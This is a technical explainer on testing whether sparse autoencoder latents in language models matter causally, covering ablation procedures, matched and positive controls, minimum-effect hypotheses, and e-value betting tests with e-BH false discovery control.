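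The study's small steering experiment doesn't settle this. The researchers amplified three latents in Gemma-3-12B and measured its accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. The abstract reports "minimal changes", but accuracy on the science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three latents. The latents may matter for reasoning, or adding such a large vector to the activations may have disrupted the model. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comparison with equally large changes in unrelated directions.

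## Testing what happens when a feature is removed

A description can accurately predict a latent's activations on new text even if the model doesn't use the latent. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene on the latent, most commonly by ablating it.

### The ablation test step by step

1. State what the ablation should damage, for example "the model gets worse at predicting legal terms, and gets worse at them by more than at other tokens".
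2. Collect prompts that played no part in choosing or describing the latent, some with the concept and some without.
3. Run the model on each prompt unchanged and record an outcome. This can be the log-probability of the correct next token, or the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. (A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities.)
4. Run the same prompts again with the latent's contribution removed or replaced, and record the same outcome.
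5. Subtract one outcome from the other for each prompt.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for control latents that are active about as often and as strongly.
7. Test whether the damage exceeds a minimum set in advance, or the damage from the controls.

Let $h$ be the activation at a token, $z_j$ the latent's activation there and $d_j$ its decoder direction. Step 4 replaces $h$ with

$$h'=h+(r-z_j)\,d_j,$$

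where $r=0$ for zero ablation and $r$ is a reference average for mean ablation. Zero ablation suits a latent that is usually inactive, because zero is its normal value. For a latent that is active on most tokens, zero may be a value the later layers rarely encounter, and the average is a milder replacement. Mean ablation has a side effect on rare latents. If a latent has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens, its average is 0.05, and the edit adds that amount to the other 99%.

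The formula changes $h$ itself, so it keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Guo and colleagues define their ablations this way. If a researcher instead compares the unchanged model with one that runs on the edited reconstruction $\hat x$, the measured damage includes the reconstruction error, which may be much larger than the effect of one latent. Running the autoencoder in both conditions also avoids this problem. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) does so, with a baseline run, a run without the selected latents and a run without an equal number of random ones.

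Another mistake is to erase everything that lies along $d_j$. Other latents overlap with that direction, so this removes some of their contributions too.

Using the same prompts with and without the ablation greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. For example, if the log-probability of the correct token has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts and the change caused by the ablation has a standard deviation of 0.2, comparing two separate sets of prompts would take about 200 times as many prompts per set to estimate the average change equally precisely.

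### Why "no effect at all" is a poor null hypothesis

Removing an active latent almost always changes the output a little, so with enough prompts a test will reject the null hypothesis of exactly no effect for nearly every active latent. If an ablation lowers the log-probability of the correct token by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the t statistic is 1 with 400 prompts and 5 with 10,000. The second result is highly significant, although a drop of 0.01 would only lower a probability of 0.300 to 0.297.

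In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single word and its variants, and measured the change in that word's logit. The average fall was significant in 178 of 208 layers after correction for multiple tests. But only 13% of the 13,827 latents for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1 when ablated (a change of about a tenth in the word's odds). For numbers and digits, the share was 58%. The significance tests are on layer averages, so they can't identify which latents matter.

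One remedy is to test against a minimum effect. The null hypothesis becomes "the average damage is at most 0.1", and a latent with an effect of 0.01 will fail the test no matter how many prompts the researcher uses. The minimum should depend on the purpose of the study.

The other remedy is a matched control. Random latents are too weak a comparison because most are inactive. In a dictionary with 6,144 latents and 32 active per token, a latent picked at random is inactive on 99.5% of tokens, and ablating it there does nothing. The size of the activation matters as well. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablated latents that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning. This affected the answer more than ablating random latents from the direct answer, but slightly less than ablating the same number of latents with the largest activations.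 The shared latents may be important because the model reuses them, or they may just have large activations. Controls with the same activation sizes would help separate these explanations.

Claims that an ablation leaves unrelated text unaffected also need care. The study of linguistic violations required the effect on well-formed sentences to stay within a small tolerance and not to differ significantly from the random control. Its significance threshold was 0.00025 because of the number of tests. A threshold this strict makes a real effect easier to miss, so the claim of no effect depends mainly on the tolerance.

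### An enrichment test and its consequences

Tianyu Wu's *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) has the most informative comparison of selection with ablation. Wu trained one TopK autoencoder on each of layers 4 and 8 of Pythia-160M and layers 8 and 16 of Pythia-410M. Wu split 1,200 passages of Wikipedia text 60/20/20 between training the autoencoder, choosing latents and testing them by ablation. Each part was a continuous block, so the parts contained different articles.

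Wu selected latents by enrichment, which is the probability that a certain token comes next when the latent is active, divided by that token's overall probability. Among the latents with enrichment above 4, Wu took the 150 highest in each setting.

Wu checked the score on four null candidates per setting: a random direction, the decoder direction of the most enriched latent with its entries shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and the rarest latent. All 16 failed, with scores of at most 1.2. Wu acknowledges that this result is weaker than it sounds, because enrichment can never exceed 1 divided by the share of tokens on which a candidate is active, so any candidate active on more than a quarter of tokens fails automatically. The first three kinds of null count as active wherever the activation has a positive component along the direction, which for a random direction could be about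 half of all tokens.

The ablation test compared two kinds of position. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the increase in the model's prediction loss where the latent's token comes next, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the increase elsewhere. The score is

$$S=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{SE}},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference. A latent had support if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. General damage to the model therefore doesn't count. Each latent also had three controls from the same layer with similar firing rates and activation sizes but different tokens, and Wu tested these on the selected latent's token.

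Of the 600 latents, 405 had enough data and a control. Ablation supported 45% of these, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls (95% confidence interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). Part of the gap comes from combining the three controls by majority rule, but the control rate was only 2% even when just the first control was used. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a latent does in the model, but more than half of the selected latents failed the ablation test. Even among the ten most enriched latents in each setting, ablation supported only 55%.

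Of the 195 excluded latents, 118 were excluded because their token, the "send" in "Townsend", appeared 140 times in one article in the selection data and never in the ablation data. A random split of passages would probably have put parts of that article in both sets, and many of these latents would then have counted towards the result.

### Could the test detect a real effect?

A failure rate of 55% could mean that the latents lack the effect or that the test fails to detect it. Wu used positive controls, interventions that should succeed, to distinguish these explanations. For each latent, the control used the gradient to find the direction in which the token's logit rises fastest, then ablated that direction.

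| Setting | Detected by the test | Damaged other predictions more |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls overall. It found support for 40% of the selected latents and none of the matched controls. Low sensitivity is therefore not the obvious explanation for the failures in this model, although the positive controls were chosen to have large effects, which makes them easier to detect than a typical latent.

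In the larger model, the positive controls often did not have the expected effect, so they are weak evidence about the test's sensitivity. Surprisingly, the selected latents did better than the controls. The published counts imply a rate of about 0.50. It seems more likely that ablating the gradient direction was a bad positive control in these layers than that the test was insensitive.

### What changed after the first run

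Wu fixed a specification on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls. Wu chose the difference in support between selected and control latents as the main result, and committed to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval for this difference included zero. In the first run, support was 0.46 for selected latents and 0.07 for controls. After seeing this result, Wu changed seven things.

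| Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a latent's token and judging the ablation | Same data | Separate data |
| Token associated with a latent | The one where it is active | The next one |
| Edit | Erase the whole component along the decoder direction | Subtract the latent's own contribution |
| Standard error | Calculated over tokens | Calculated over passages |
| Controls | One, matched on firing rate | Three, also matched on average activation |
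| Confidence interval | Also resamples passages | Resamples only settings and groups of latents that share a token |
| Latents with too few occurrences | Kept in the total | Excluded |

Most of these changes are improvements. For instance, a language model predicts the next token, so the damage should appear in that prediction. The last change favours the claim, because counting the excluded latents as failures would lower the support from 0.45 to 0.31. Still, the difference was already 0.39 in the first run, so the later choices did not create it. They mainly reduced the rate for controls. The disclosure lets readers work this out, which is a good argument for publishing the first result next to the revised one.

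### What a failed ablation can mean

The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the latent for the claimed purpose. There are at least three others.

Redundancy can hide a feature's effect in an ablation test, which removes the feature and measures what changes. If two latents carry the same information and the later layers need only one of them, removing either one alone does nothing. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found latents in GPT-2 that each favoured one name in the indirect-object task (naming the person who receives something). Removing a latent reduced the correct name's logit advantage by 0.67 on average when the correct name was the name it favoured, and had almost no effect otherwise. But the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen of these latents removed together, so a test that counted only right and wrong answers would have missed nearly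 all of the effect.

How easily a model replaces a latent may also depend on the dictionary. When Cho and colleagues ablated single-word latents from Llama Scope, a public collection, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. But 70% of a set of these latents changed the word's logit by more than 0.1. Whether such a latent counts as necessary therefore depends on whether the researcher chose rank or logit as the outcome.

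Low power is another possibility. Suppose that an ablation raises the loss by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level would detect this increase about 15% of the time with 30 positions, the fewest that Wu allowed, and 82% of the time with 300.

Finally, the description may be wrong. The latent that a public database linked to web development responded instead to the programming language Dart. It might matter a great deal for predicting Dart code, but a test on web pages without any Dart would find no effect.

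*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a negative result that has more than one possible explanation. The latent that ranked first for GPT-2's failures on the indirect-object task had the label "cryptographic key". Setting it to zero on 45 prompts about keys slightly lowered the model's accuracy instead of restoring it. The study mentions that several latents may contribute to the failures. However, the latent ranked first with only one of the seeds tested, which makes it more plausible that this latent simply does not cause the failures.

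Wu also added each latent where it was normally inactive and checked whether this made its token easier to predict. Of the 222 latents that had failed the ablation test, 100 passed this one, as we would expect if other latents had compensated for the removed ones. But this was not the planned test and it had no matched controls, so for some of the 100, adding any similar latent may have worked as well. Thirty percent of the latents passed neither test. Removing groups of latents with similar activations tests for redundancy more directly.

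### Betting against the null hypothesis

Researchers can add prompts to an ablation experiment one at a time, which tempts them to check the results as they go and stop when they are significant. Ordinary p-values aren't valid under this kind of stopping. Someone who checks a 5% test at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false positive.

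E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the money we hold after a series of bets. For each new prompt, we ablate a latent and its matched control, and we win if ablating the latent causes more damage. The null hypothesis is that our chance of winning is at most half, whatever has happened so far. We start with 1 unit of money and bet half of what we have on each prompt, so a win multiplies our money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, each bet multiplies our money by at most 1 on average, so we can't expect to make a profit, and ending with much more than we started with is evidence against the null hypothesis.

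The sequence of fortunes is an e-process. Its value is an e-value at whatever point we stop, even if we decide when to stop by looking at the results. Ville's inequality gives the corresponding error rate:

$$P(\text{the fortune ever reaches }1/\alpha)\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose we stop as soon as we have 20 units. Our average fortune when we stop is still at most 1, so we can reach 20 at most one time in twenty.

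The same idea works for a minimum effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses it for interventions on networks whose outcome $B_t$ is between 0 and 1. With $m$ as the minimum, the fortune after $n$ prompts is

$$K_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big),$$

where the size of the bet $\lambda_t$ can depend on earlier prompts but not on the current one. To test whether an effect exceeds $m$, every $\lambda_t$ must be zero or positive, and small enough that the fortune can't become negative.

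By a simple formula that Asiaee gives, estimating such an average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 prompts if the researcher fixes the number in advance, and about 4,200 if the researcher can stop at any time. Betting methods avoid much of this increase when the outcome varies little. In Asiaee's experiments, which included circuits in GPT-2, they needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions than the simple anytime formula.

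A bet that is too large can lose money even when the effect is real. If a latent beats its control 65% of the time, turning 1 unit into 297 would take about 270 prompts on average when each bet is half of the current money, but only about 125 when each bet is 30%. If the latent beats its control 60% of the time, betting half each time would lose nearly all the money in the long run. Asiaee therefore adjusts the size of each bet based on the results so far.

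Even when testing by betting, ten prompts from one template may count as one piece of evidence, and changing the outcome or the description midway starts a new test. The e-value is the fortune when the test stops, not its earlier peak.

### Selecting latents with e-values

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. Ren and Barber use this rule, called e-BH, in the last step of combining knockoff draws. For $K$ candidates and a target false discovery rate of $\alpha$, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $K/(k\alpha)$, and selects the top $k$ candidates. The rule keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ however the e-values depend on each other, which is useful here because researchers usually ablate all the candidates on the same prompts. To prove this, suppose the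 rule selects $R$ candidates. Each has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so each false one adds $1/R\le\alpha e_j/K$ to the share of false discoveries. That share is therefore at most the sum of $\alpha e_j/K$ over all the null candidates. Each null e-value has an average of at most 1 and there are at most $K$ of them, so the average share is at most $\alpha$, with no assumption about how the e-values are related.

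With 89 candidates and a target of 5%, the rule has these requirements:

| Latents selected | E-value each one needs | Straight wins with half-sized bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,780 | 19 |
| 2 | 890 | 17 |
| 6 | 297 | 15 |
| 10 | 178 | 13 |
| 20 | 89 | 12 |

To make six discoveries, each of the six e-values must be at least $89/(6\times0.05)$, or about 297. Fourteen straight wins give $1.5^{14}\approx292$, just below the threshold, and fifteen give about 438. A latent that wins 80% of the time would need about 31 prompts on average to reach it.

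An ordinary test can be more efficient if its assumptions hold. If exactly nine prompts are planned in advance, nine wins give a p-value of 1/512, which is below the Benjamini–Hochberg limit of 0.0034 for six discoveries out of 89. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its target, which reduces its power.

E-values make it easy to continue an experiment. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that e-BH keeps its guarantee even when the researcher stops all the e-processes at a time that depends on the data. If a latent's e-value is 40 when testing stops, it falls short of the threshold of 297, but a second team could test the latent on new prompts. If that test gave an e-value of 8, the team could multiply the two values to reach 320.

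### Six latents from GPT-2

Rudransh Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a poster at ICML's 2026 Hypothesis Testing Workshop, applies this approach to sparse autoencoders. It builds an e-process for each latent from paired ablations and selects latents with e-BH.

The first test used an artificial task where the correct latents were known. At a target of 5%, the method made no false discoveries with any of 10 seeds, and it found latents with larger effects more often. This agrees with the theory, but ten runs are too few to confirm the 5% limit, because the chance of a run with at least one false discovery could still be as high as 31%.

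The second test used GPT-2 small, public autoencoders and the indirect-object task. From 89 candidates, again at 5%, the method selected six latents, five of which had published descriptions that fit the task. It would help to know how many of the other 83 did too, because candidates for a task tend to have relevant descriptions whether or not those latents are necessary for the model to perform it. On the same data, Gaussian knockoffs selected no latents.

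Knockoffs and Khera's ablation method with e-values test different null hypotheses, so we can't conclude that ablation is more powerful. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents, while Khera's method tests whether the output depends on the latent being there. Knockoffs can miss near-duplicates because each makes the other redundant, but ablating them may still change the output.

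At a target of 5%, knockoff+ selects either at least 20 latents or none, so it also could not have returned a list of six. The empty list is therefore poor evidence that the knockoffs detected no signal.

A fairer comparison would use an artificial task with at least 40 relevant latents, each of which both adds information and affects the output, so that the two null hypotheses are true for the same candidates. It would give both methods the same number of model runs and compare how many relevant latents each finds.
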